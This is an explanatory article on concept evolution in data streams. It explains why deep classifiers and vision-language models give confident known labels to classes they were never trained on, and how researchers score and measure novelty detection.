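# Concept evolution in data streams: when a deep network meets a class it was never trained on

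## What concept evolution means for a classifier at work

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, network connections by the kind of attack they carry, or scans by disease. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units and learn from a large set of labelled examples. The developers choose the classes before training begins, and an ordinary network can assign an input only to one of those classes. Concept evolution occurs when a class that isn't among them appears after the network is put into use.

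Suppose a photo archive trains a network to sort members' uploads into four classes: car, dog, cat and airplane. For some months, members upload only pictures of these. Then one member uploads a picture of a bus, and soon others do too. The network files the buses, most likely under "car", without flagging them as a new class.

The uploads form a data stream. *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (Gaudreault, 2026) describes a stream as a continuous, ordered and possibly endless set of examples, which leaves a system with limited memory and limited time for each prediction. The archive cannot keep every picture for later study, and its staff cannot look at each one as it arrives, so the buses may sit in the wrong folder for a long time. That does little harm, but *DeepStreamCE* (Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah, 2020) lists autonomous vehicles, flight control and medical image classification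 as settings where the same mistake is serious.

### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each inner layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new set of numbers called activations. Different layers respond to different features of the picture, so inspecting the activations, as Chambers and colleagues explain, means looking at the picture's feature space instead of its pixel space.

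Feature space is easier to imagine for a layer with only two units. Each picture produces two activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and their feature spaces have as many dimensions, but each picture is still a single point. After training, pictures of cars tend to lie close together, pictures of dogs lie close together somewhere else, and we can measure how far a new picture is from either group. It is hard to predict where pictures of buses will lie, but their wheels and windows probably put them nearer the cars than the cats.

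The last layer turns activations into logits, which are raw scores, one for each known class. Suppose the bus picture yields 2.0 for car, 1.0 for airplane, −0.5 for cat and −1.0 for dog. A formula called softmax converts these into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The result for car is 7.39 and the total is 11.08, so car's share is 67%. Airplane gets 25%, cat 5% and dog 3%. Bus gets no share because it has no logit. The network outputs the label with the largest share, which here is car.

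A closed-set classifier is a network that can only answer with one of the known classes. It relies on what *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption, that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. *AdaDeepStream* (Chambers, Gaber and Ghomeshi, 2023) starts from the problem that such a network wrongly gives each new class a label it learned in training.

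### When a class counts as new

The formal definition needs two sets of labels. Write L_train for the labels available at training time and L_stream for the larger set that the network's inputs turn out to need. In the archive,

L_train = {car, dog, cat, airplane}

L_stream = L_train ∪ {bus}

Concept evolution has occurred when L_stream contains at least one label that L_train lacks. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) use the same two sets in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* and allow any number k of added classes. They treat a class as new until someone retrains the model and adds the class to L_train.

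"Training time" is imprecise, though, for a system that people keep retraining. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) gives a stricter rule. Its system uses an ensemble, a set of models that run side by side, and replaces old models with ones trained on newer data. A class is existing, or known, if at least one model currently in the ensemble was trained on examples of it. Otherwise it is novel, or new. An archive with a single network has an ensemble of one, so only that network's training data matter.

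Under this rule, a class is new relative to a model, however long it has existed in the world. Buses have been on the roads for more than a century but are still new to the archive's network. A known class can also become new again. Suppose that members stop uploading pictures of airplanes, and the archive keeps training replacement models on recent uploads. When the last model that learned airplanes leaves the ensemble, airplane stops being a known class, and the next picture of one belongs to a new class. Masud and colleagues accept this outcome, and their method is meant to detect the returning class as novel again.

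Other researchers are less satisfied with the 2009 rule. Oliveira and colleagues use a separate term, recurring class, for a forgotten class that comes back. Gaudreault counts it as an error when a system takes a returning class for a novel one, and suggests a possible remedy: a long-term memory from which the system can recover the old class. The disagreement seems to be about purpose. A network that has forgotten the airplane class will misfile an airplane just as it misfiles a bus, so the 2009 rule suits anyone who wants to predict the network's mistakes. But the archive's staff will care that an airplane folder already exists and that they don't have to name the class or collect examples from scratch.

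### Drift, outliers and open-set recognition

Known classes change as well. This year's cars have different shapes from those of ten years ago, and in January they have snow on their roofs. This is concept drift, which Oliveira and colleagues define as a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. They distinguish virtual drift, in which the pictures within a class change but keep their label, as when cars get new shapes, from real drift, in which the correct label for the same picture changes. Real drift occurs if the staff decide that a photograph of a dog sitting in a car, which they used to file under car, now goes under dog. Unlike the arrival of buses, neither kind of drift adds a label to the list.

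Concept drift and concept evolution are easy to confuse in practice. Chambers and colleagues mention work that defines concept evolution as a form of drift, and Gaudreault warns that a known class can drift so far that an algorithm mistakes it for a new one. But drift in the car class calls for fresh examples of cars, whereas concept evolution calls for a fifth output. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, treats them as two tasks on the same stream, using paired autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct an input) that adapt independently.

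An outlier is a single input that lies outside the region covered by the training data. Every bus should be an outlier, but Masud and colleagues list noise, drift and too little training data as other causes. A car photographed through a wet windscreen may lie as far out as a bus, so a detector needs several outliers to distinguish a new class from bad photographs. ECSMiner, the algorithm in the 2009 paper, relies on the assumption that members of a class lie close to one another (cohesion) and far from members of other classes (separation). Under that assumption, fifty outliers suggest a new class if they lie close together and bad photographs if they are scattered. How close they must be is a matter of choice because, as Gaudreault concedes, the field has no formal definition of a cohesive group.

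Image-recognition researchers mostly study unseen classes outside data streams. In open-set recognition, as Salehi and colleagues define it, developers train a model on K of N classes and then test it on inputs from all N. The model has to label the K classes correctly and reject the rest. In the photo archive example, K is 4 and N is 5. Out-of-distribution detection is almost the same task when the classifier has several classes, and much of the difference is in how models are tested. Open-set studies usually hold back some classes from one dataset, while out-of-distribution studies tend to add inputs from a different dataset, such as X-rays in the case of the photo archive.

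Methods in both fields usually judge each input by itself and do nothing further with the inputs they reject. For concept evolution, Gaudreault requires a detector also to recognise when a set of rejected inputs forms a group, and sees the possible addition of that group to the model as part of what separates the problem from open-set recognition. Gaudreault calls this work novelty detection, which can confuse readers who move between the two literatures, because Salehi and colleagues use that term for the case K = 1, where the model learns one normal class and everything else is abnormal.

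### How a new class arrives

Writers on drift distinguish four patterns of change. Gaudreault and Oliveira and colleagues define them for shifts in a distribution, but the patterns also apply to new classes with a small change. When a class drifts, its new form replaces the old one, whereas a new class usually appears alongside the known ones, so the stream still contains cars. Each row below shows twelve successive vehicle pictures from the archive's stream, with C for car, V for van, M for minibus and B for bus.

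| Pattern | Twelve vehicle pictures in order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | C C C C C C B B C B B C | Buses arrive at their full rate from one moment on |
| Gradual | C C C B C C C B C B B B | Buses are rare at first and then become common |
| Incremental | C C C V V V M M M B B B | The pictures pass through intermediate forms |
| Recurring | C B B C C C C C C B B C | Buses disappear for a time and come back |

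Chambers and colleagues regard the arrival of a new class as an abrupt change. That fits a laboratory stream where someone introduces a class held back from training, but new classes may arrive more slowly outside the laboratory. If one upload in a thousand shows a bus, a system that stores outliers for a limited time may discard the first bus image before the second arrives. Gaudreault studies this effect using test streams with an adjustable setting called concept sparsity. At a value of 1, every class is equally likely to come next. At 10, the class that appeared last has ten times the weight of any other, so its members come in runs and a detector may find them more easily.

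Better detection would not remove one difficulty with the incremental pattern. Whether a van is an unusual car or the first sign of a new class depends on how the archive's staff would label it, and two sensible people might disagree.

### Label delay and the decision deadline

In the archive, a member of staff eventually looks at a picture and gives it its true label. The time between the picture's arrival and its labelling is the label delay, which Masud and colleagues write as T_l. The delay can be zero, positive but finite, or infinite if nobody ever supplies labels. Oliveira and colleagues call these cases immediate, delayed and infinite latency. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) assumes no delay and describes the assumption as common. This assumption is convenient but often false. Masud and colleagues give the example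 of credit card fraud, where the card company learns the true label of a payment only after the customer reports it.

The other interval is the decision deadline, T_c, the longest the system may wait before it must label an input. While all the classes are known, the system can label each input at once, so the deadline can be zero. When new classes can appear, waiting is useful because a single picture of a bus looks like any other outlier until enough similar pictures have come in.

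In some of their tests, Masud and colleagues used a label delay of 1,000 time units and a deadline of 400. If one picture arrives per time unit and picture 5,000 has just arrived, the staff have supplied true labels for every picture up to 4,000. The classifier has labelled every picture up to 4,600, and its label is the only one available for pictures 4,001 to 4,600. Some of the latest 400 pictures may still be waiting for a label from the classifier.

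If the deadline is raised to 1,000 pictures, a classifier that holds a picture back for the full time answers no sooner than the staff provide the true label, and the stretch of 600 pictures disappears. Masud and colleagues therefore require T_c to be smaller than T_l. Otherwise, the archive could wait for its staff to label the doubtful pictures that the detector is meant to resolve.

Because of the delay, the archive contains no labelled bus for at least T_l after the first one arrives, so any detection in that period has to work without labelled examples. A longer deadline makes this easier, and in the 2009 tests the share of missed inputs fell as the deadline grew, but only some users can wait that long.

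### Counting the errors

Suppose now that the archive adds a detector that can declare a picture new, and that 100 of the next 1,000 uploads show buses.

| True class | Declared new | Given a known label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Car, dog, cat or airplane | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 855 pictures in the second row, 25 have the wrong known label, such as dogs labelled as cats. The usual measures all come from these counts.

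| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-new rate (M_new) | Share of new-class inputs with a known label | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False-new rate (F_new) | Share of known-class inputs declared new | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of "new" declarations that are right | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Recall | Share of new-class inputs declared new | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| F-measure (F1) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 71% |
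| Overall error | Share of all inputs with a wrong answer | (20 + 45 + 25) / 1,000 | 9% |

Recall is 100% minus the missed-new rate, so a network that misses 20% of new-class items has a recall of 80%. The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either of its parts is low. Overall error is the least informative figure when a new class is rare. If 10 of 1,000 uploads are buses, missing all of them adds only one percentage point to the error.

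Rarity also distorts precision. If the 100 buses arrive among 10,000 uploads, the same detector, which misses 20% of buses and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures, still finds 80 buses but also flags 495 of the 9,900 other pictures. Precision drops from 64% to 14%. The staff who check the alarms would notice the drop, even though both error rates are unchanged.

Gaudreault also objects that the F-measure and the missed-new and false-new rates all leave out errors among the known classes, such as dogs labelled as cats, and that it is awkward to rank systems by two separate rates. For the ranking problem, Gaudreault proposes the harmonic mean of the two success rates, here 80% and 95%, which gives 87%. This still treats all new classes as one. If horses had arrived along with the buses and the detector had put both into one group, this would count as a success in the table.

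Each of these figures also depends on a threshold. Many detectors first compute an unfamiliarity score, a number meant to be high when the input belongs to no known class, and declare a picture new if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random new-class input scores higher than a random known-class input. If two pictures of buses, the new class, score 0.9 and 0.4, and three pictures from known classes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bus scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bus and one known picture, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Even with a good AUROC, the archive still has to choose a threshold.

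The count table also doesn't show when the 20 missed buses appeared. One detector might miss the first 20 and catch every bus after that, while another might catch four in five from the start. Gaudreault's time to detection distinguishes them by counting the members of a class from its first appearance until the system first declares one of them new. The count is 21 for the first detector and could be 1 for the second.

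## Why the network gives an unseen class a known label

A closed-set classifier has no logit for "bus", so it divides the probability for a picture of a bus among the photo archive's four classes. In practice the largest share is often high, although the classifier could also give each class 25%, in which case a threshold on the largest share would catch the picture. A smaller network, trained only on airplanes and automobiles and then shown a frog, illustrates how a high share can arise.

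### What softmax throws away

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frog yields a logit of 2 for airplane and 5 for automobile. Raising e to these powers gives 7.4 and 148.4, so automobile gets 148.4 / 155.8, or 95.3%. Now suppose the logits are −4 and −1 instead. The powers are 0.018 and 0.368, and automobile's share is again 95.3%. Both logits are lower by 6, which divides both powers by the same number (e⁶, about 403), and that number cancels when softmax divides by the total. With two classes, the larger share depends only on the gap d between the logits:

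share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 3 between the two logits gives the larger one a softmax share of 95.3%, whatever their values. Logits of −4 and −1 might suggest that the picture looks like neither class, but the softmax shares don't reflect how low both logits are. Training doesn't give the level of the logits a fixed meaning either, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax shares, and adding 6 to every logit doesn't change it.

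### The factor that nobody estimates

The 95.3% is an estimate of something, though it's easy to mistake what. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) writes it as p(y | x, y ∈ F), where x is the input, y its class and F the set of familiar classes. In words, it is the probability of a class given the picture and given that the picture belongs to some known class. The probability that the archive's staff would want has a second factor:

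P(automobile | picture) = P(automobile | picture, known class) × P(known class | picture)

If there is a 2% chance that the frog picture shows any known class, the probability that it shows the predicted class is 0.953 × 0.02, or about 1.9%. There is a 98% chance that it shows a class outside the list.

An ordinary network never estimates the second factor because every training picture belongs to a known class, so the factor is always 1 in training. The factor also depends on the stream, since a doubtful picture is more likely to show something new in an archive where a tenth of the uploads do than in one where new classes are rare.

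Good calibration on the known classes therefore doesn't help much. When a well-calibrated network gives labels with 95% confidence, about 95% of them are correct. Developers usually check this on pictures of known classes, so a network can pass the check while giving every frog a known label with 95% confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that calibration methods don't resolve overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs. A threshold on the softmax share does help somewhat, according to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which introduced a modified output layer called OpenMax.

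### Far from the training data

Nothing so far explains why the gap between the logits should be large for a frog. If it were 0.1, automobile would get only 52%. We can expect a large gap for inputs very far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type, tends to 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction.

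The proof concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own linear formula.

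Multiplying every pixel value of a picture by a growing number α moves the input outwards from the origin along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region can't re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose in this last region the airplane logit is 0.5α + 1 and the automobile logit is 0.8α − 2.

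| α | Airplane logit | Automobile logit | Gap | Automobile's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 30 | 16 | 22 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 21 | 30 | 9 | 99.99% |

The fastest-rising logit's lead over the others grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 100%. This requires the rates to differ, so Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition they regard as very weak. Logits can still tie for the fastest rate in some directions, but these are a vanishing share of all directions, so the result holds for almost every direction.

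Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all the logits by a constant, only slows the growth of the gap. A radial basis function network avoids this growth because each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the logits approach zero and the shares even out. Rashid and colleagues point out that the theorem also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input and so keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data and does not keep them bounded. Even bounded logits can produce high confidence, since a gap of 10 already gives the top class a share of 99.995%.

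Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They therefore ran tests. In one, they fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and multiplied the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they brought the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images.

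Most new classes lie much nearer to the training data than noise does, so the same network's behaviour on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs from a hundred other classes, is a better guide. The network's largest share averaged 94.9% on test pictures of its own classes and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, but the values for the two groups overlap heavily. A threshold that keeps 95% of the known pictures (a false-new rate of 5%) also lets through most of the CIFAR-100 pictures (a missed-new rate of 71.5%).

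Hein and colleagues also trained a version of the network to give low confidence on noise. Its average confidence on noise dropped from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100 was still 76.4%. High confidence on unseen objects in ordinary photographs therefore seems to be a separate problem from the one in the theorem.

### Close to the training data

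Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain these nearer cases. A trained network contains detectors for features that helped it separate the known classes, such as wheels or wings, and each logit is a weighted sum of the detectors' activations. The network has no detector for the distinctive features of a new class, such as frogs. An object from that class also activates fewer of the useful detectors, so its logits tend to be low. According to the hypothesis, methods that use logits to detect new classes rely mainly on this absence of familiar features.

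In an invented example, the automobile logit is the sum of a wheel activation and a windscreen activation. A car gives 3 + 2 = 5. A frog gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is easy to distinguish from a car, but a bus gives 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, which is almost the same.

The first evidence came from Dietterich and Guyer, who trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the activations above 1. Pictures of the six known classes produced about ten such activations on average, compared with about six for the other four classes. Plots of the feature space showed the known classes in separate clusters away from the centre and the new classes mostly in the centre.

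Fewer activations could mean that the new pictures had duller backgrounds. To check, the two researchers used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. They trained a network on eight of its classes, including airplane, boat and dog, and held back seven, including bus, car and cat. Then they blurred only the object in each known picture and recorded which activations changed. Those that fell had been responding to the object.

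After identifying these features, they compared the largest logit of each held-back picture with the average for the known class it resembled. In the picture scored as least familiar, features that normally respond to the known object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall. The other types they measured together accounted for another 1.3. Across all 857 held-back pictures, the same features explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the pictures scored as most familiar, they were even more active than in an average picture of the known class.

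This fits the hypothesis well, although the blurring left each object's outline intact and so may not have affected features that respond to shape. Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions of the hypothesis. If a detector responds to missing features, hiding a known object should make the detector treat it as new. Before blurring, the largest logit separated known from new PASCAL pictures with an AUROC of 0.671, which is already poor. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to guessing.

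They also predicted that a network that had learned more features would be better at detecting new classes, because more features could be absent. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new, and trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. New classes still produced fewer activations than known ones in the second network, so the extra training seems to have improved its detection of familiar features without giving it features for the new classes.

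The same experiments suggest that softmax removes less of the signal than the frog arithmetic implies. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit gave an AUROC of 0.883 and the largest softmax share gave 0.878. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.757 and 0.726. A likely reason is that weak activations shrink the gaps between the logits as well as their level, and softmax still reflects those gaps.

No choice of output formula can prevent the confusion that arises when a new class shares its features with a known one. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap". The more a new category resembles a known one, the more likely the network is to confuse them with high confidence. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, give the example of a detector for which rockets are normal and airplanes are not. The airplanes lie close to the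 rockets in feature space, so a detector that relies on familiarity accepts them as normal. A picture with two objects can also mislead the network. If a frog sits on the bonnet of a car, the car supplies all the familiar features and the logit stays high.

Sivaprasad and Fritz think detectors should also look for the presence of novelty. Their method measures how much of an input the network's computation does not account for and adds this to a familiarity score. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks. However, on a test that pairs each class with its closest relatives, the gain over familiarity alone was one percentage point, so closely related classes remain hard to distinguish even for a method designed with this weakness in mind.

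### Yes/no outputs and an "other" class

One remedy is to drop the requirement that the shares sum to one and give each class an independent yes/no output, which turns its logit z into 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The level of the logits then matters. Logits of 2 and 5 give 88% for airplane and 99% for automobile, while −4 and −1 give 2% and 27%, so the network would reject the frog in the second case.

But training pushes the automobile output toward zero only on pictures of airplanes, because those are the only other pictures in the training set. It never trains that output to be low for a frog. A bus that has the features of an automobile still gets a high automobile logit. Far from the training data, the change helps only in some directions. If every logit keeps falling as the input moves away in a given direction, all the outputs approach zero, but if even one logit keeps rising, its output approaches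 100%.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six large models that match pictures to class names. SigLIP scores each match with a yes/no function, while the other five use softmax. SigLIP separated correct answers from errors on unlisted classes with an AUROC of 0.81. The other five reached between 0.80 and 0.85, each using the score that worked best for it. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of yes/no outputs, but it gives no sign that they solve the problem.

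Another remedy is to add an "other" class and train it on assorted pictures that belong to none of the known classes. This supplies the evidence that ordinary training lacks, at least for things that resemble those pictures, but it guarantees nothing for other inputs. In the theorem's terms, "other" is one more logit that changes at a constant rate in the last region, and in many directions the logit of some known class may rise faster.

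Rashid and colleagues fix the far-away case by computing the extra logit from the squares of the activations, with weights that must be positive. When the activations double, an ordinary logit can roughly double but the extra one roughly quadruples, so it eventually exceeds all the others. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one Hein and colleagues use, they prove that "other" has the highest logit far enough out in almost every direction. The proof doesn't cover nearer inputs, for which they still train the extra class on a separate collection of outside images.

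In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that putting everything outside the known classes into one class forces the network to treat animals and vehicles as the same kind of thing, and that so many examples in one class can overwhelm the known classes. In a test on part of CIFAR-10, they got much better results by replacing the single class with one stand-in class for each known class. Doubling the number of stand-ins improved the results only slightly more and took 60% longer.

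### Models that choose from a list of names

Vision-language models seem to avoid this problem more thoroughly. They learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a point, and another turns text into a point in the same space. To classify a picture, the user supplies a list of class names and the model picks the name whose point is most similar to the picture's. The archive's staff could add "bus" by typing it into the list, without any training. Such a model has probably seen buses, frogs and most other common objects, so it might seem that no class would be new to it.

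Miller and colleagues reject this because the model still compares the picture only with the names on its list, so it gives a picture of something unlisted a listed name. The closed-set assumption now applies to the list instead of the training data. The model may have learned about buses in training, but if "bus" isn't on the list, it will label a bus as something else. This stretches the usual meaning of a new class, but the mistake is the same.

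The main test used 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each picture went through every model twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong, and the test measured whether the models' confidence could reveal these errors. With confidence thresholds that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, roughly half of all accepted answers were errors. That proportion depends on how many unlisted pictures the test contains. The published counts also imply that between 53% and 69% of the pictures without a correct name passed the threshold, a rate that doesn't depend on their number. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the models had to reject at least 88% of their correct ones.

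This is a severe test because ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, so removing "beagle" leaves many plausible wrong answers. A network might do better on an archive with a few very different classes. But the results for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, were no more encouraging. Miller and colleagues tested seven detectors on everyday scenes with 80 classes. At thresholds that kept 95% of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct, even though most of these detectors already have a "background" option.

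Miller and colleagues tested a form of "other" option by adding meaningless words such as "braxl" to the list of class names and counting a picture as unknown if it matched one of them best. With 2,500 such words, the model ImageBind made 22,872 errors on unlisted classes instead of 50,000. Its accuracy on listed classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it matched about 4,000 pictures of listed classes to meaningless words. For some models, the words mainly removed low-confidence errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. Adding more real names related to the ImageNet classes made the models worse at both naming listed objects and spotting unlisted ones.

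*QueryAdapter* (2025), which adapts vision-language models to search for objects that a user describes, addresses the same problem, that defining a list of classes brings back the closed-set assumption. It captions the objects it has already seen and uses the most common names as negative classes. The list then fits the surroundings better, but an object that no caption has mentioned can still be given a listed name.

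### Models that answer in free text

A multimodal language model answers questions about a picture in text, so it can produce any name it has learned. Given a picture of a bus, it can output "bus" even if the archive has no folder for buses. The staff could compare the answer with their list and treat a mismatch as a sign of a new class.

Whether a multimodal model gives an unseen class a known label depends largely on how researchers ask the question. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. Annotators had rechecked the pictures and found 1,345 that no name on the list fit. The table compares how often each model gave an answer that was not on the list for these pictures and for ordinary ones, which had a single label confirmed by the annotators.

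| Model | Off-list answers, ordinary pictures | Off-list answers, no listed name fits |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 23.6% | 42.5% |

All four models gave a name outside the list more often when no listed name fitted the image, so the image does have some influence. They still gave a listed name in most of these cases, and InternVL3.5 did so 97.5% of the time. However, they were following instructions, and an explicit "none of these" option might have produced different figures. An off-list answer also doesn't reliably indicate an unseen class. When Kisel and colleagues matched Qwen3-VL's off-list answers to the nearest class name, 38.75% were correct, so many of them were just other words for a listed class.

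When the models aren't given a list of classes, they can name whatever they see, but the usual scoring method maps their answers back to a fixed list. Kisel and colleagues convert each free answer into the nearest ImageNet name so that they can compute an accuracy. For one picture of a bird by the sea, GPT-4o answered "seagull", a class that ImageNet lacks. The annotators, who had to use ImageNet's names, had labelled the bird an albatross. If none of the 1,000 names fits a picture, any answer counts as correct, so a model's accuracy doesn't fall when it gives an unfamiliar object a familiar label.

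Free answers also lower some models' accuracy on the listed classes. When free answers were matched to the nearest class name, GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the corrected labels, compared with 82.4% when it was given a list. Qwen3-VL did better without a list, scoring 76.7% compared with 74.4%. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on ten datasets. Their free answers were better than those of earlier open-world methods but worse than those of CLIP, an older vision-language model, when CLIP had a fixed list. Many of the errors the paper describes involve the level of detail or the distinction between very similar classes. In the archive, "vehicle" would be a correct answer for a bus but wouldn't help decide whether the bus needs a new folder.

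Some systems put example pictures in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, found that models struggle with open-world classification when these examples contain imperfect information. This is a problem in a data stream, where reliable examples of a new class are missing at first.

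These measurements may understate what current models can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API. A free-text model can probably name most of the things that an archive's members photograph. But ImageNet's classes are all older than the models in these tests, so the tests can't show how a model handles a product launched after its training ended or a disease that doctors haven't yet described. The model has learned no name for such things, and the easiest answer is the name of something similar.

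## How one input is scored as unfamiliar

A closed-set network has no output for a bus, but the numbers it computes while choosing a label may still show that a picture is unusual. An unfamiliarity score combines those numbers into one. Some scores need only the logits. Others compare the picture's activations with those of the training pictures, so the system has to store some information about its training data. The photo archive could add any of the basic scores to its existing network without retraining it.

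### Scores from the logits

Here z_c is the logit of class c and p_c is its softmax probability. High values of either suggest a known class, so each formula starts with a minus sign to make the score higher for less familiar inputs.

softmax score = −max p_c

highest-logit score = −max z_c

energy score = −log Σ e^(z_c)

The energy score is the natural logarithm of the sum of e^(z_c) over all known classes, a calculation called log-sum-exp. The softmax score is the oldest of the three, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

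The three scores differ on the frog's two logit pairs, (2, 5) and (−4, −1), which softmax can't tell apart.

| Logits | Highest share | Highest logit | Sum of e^(z_c) | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 95.3% | 5 | 155.8 | 5.05 |
| −4 and −1 | 95.3% | −1 | 0.386 | −0.95 |

The highest logit and the log-sum-exp both differ by 6 between the rows, so a threshold on either could reject the second picture and accept the first. Such a threshold helps detect new classes only if they produce lower logits, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

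With two classes, the log-sum-exp is almost the same as the highest logit, but with many classes the two can differ enough to rank inputs differently. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces one logit of 6 and 999 logits of 0 for one picture, which gives a log-sum-exp of 7.25. For another picture, it produces 1,000 logits of 1, which gives 7.91. The energy score ranks the second picture as more familiar, even though every class has the same 0.1% share.

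### Distances in feature space

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture lies from the nearest class mean and takes into account how much the activations normally vary:

Mahalanobis score = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The vector f contains the picture's activations, usually from the last inner layer, and μ_c is the average of the same activations over the training pictures of class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each activation varies within the classes and which activations vary together. If the activations vary independently, the formula squares the difference between f and μ_c for each activation, divides the square by that activation's variance, and adds up the results.

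Suppose there are two activations, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the average car by 2 in the first activation scores 4/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second activation instead, it scores 4/0.25 = 16. The ordinary distance is 2 in both cases, but cars often differ that much in the first activation and almost never in the second.

The nearest-neighbour score compares the picture with individual training pictures:

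nearest-neighbour score = distance from f to the k-th closest training picture

With k above 1, a single odd training picture can't make its surroundings count as familiar. The nearest-neighbour score also avoids a weakness of the Mahalanobis score, which treats each class as one cloud around its mean. If side views and front views of cars form two separate clouds, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and a bus that lands there is scored as a typical car. The nearest-neighbour score would be high for that bus, but it requires the archive to store the activations of its training pictures and search them for every upload.

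None of these scores is best on every network. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared them on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers call new classes "near" if they resemble the known ones and "far" if they don't. The table gives the AUROC for near classes, then for far classes.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.768 / 0.863 |
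| Highest logit | 0.683 / 0.835 | 0.765 / 0.896 | 0.757 / 0.848 |
| Energy | 0.624 / 0.790 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.732 / 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.739 / 0.907 | 0.686 / 0.903 | 0.714 / 0.892 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 / 0.927 | 0.554 / 0.741 | 0.752 / 0.915 |

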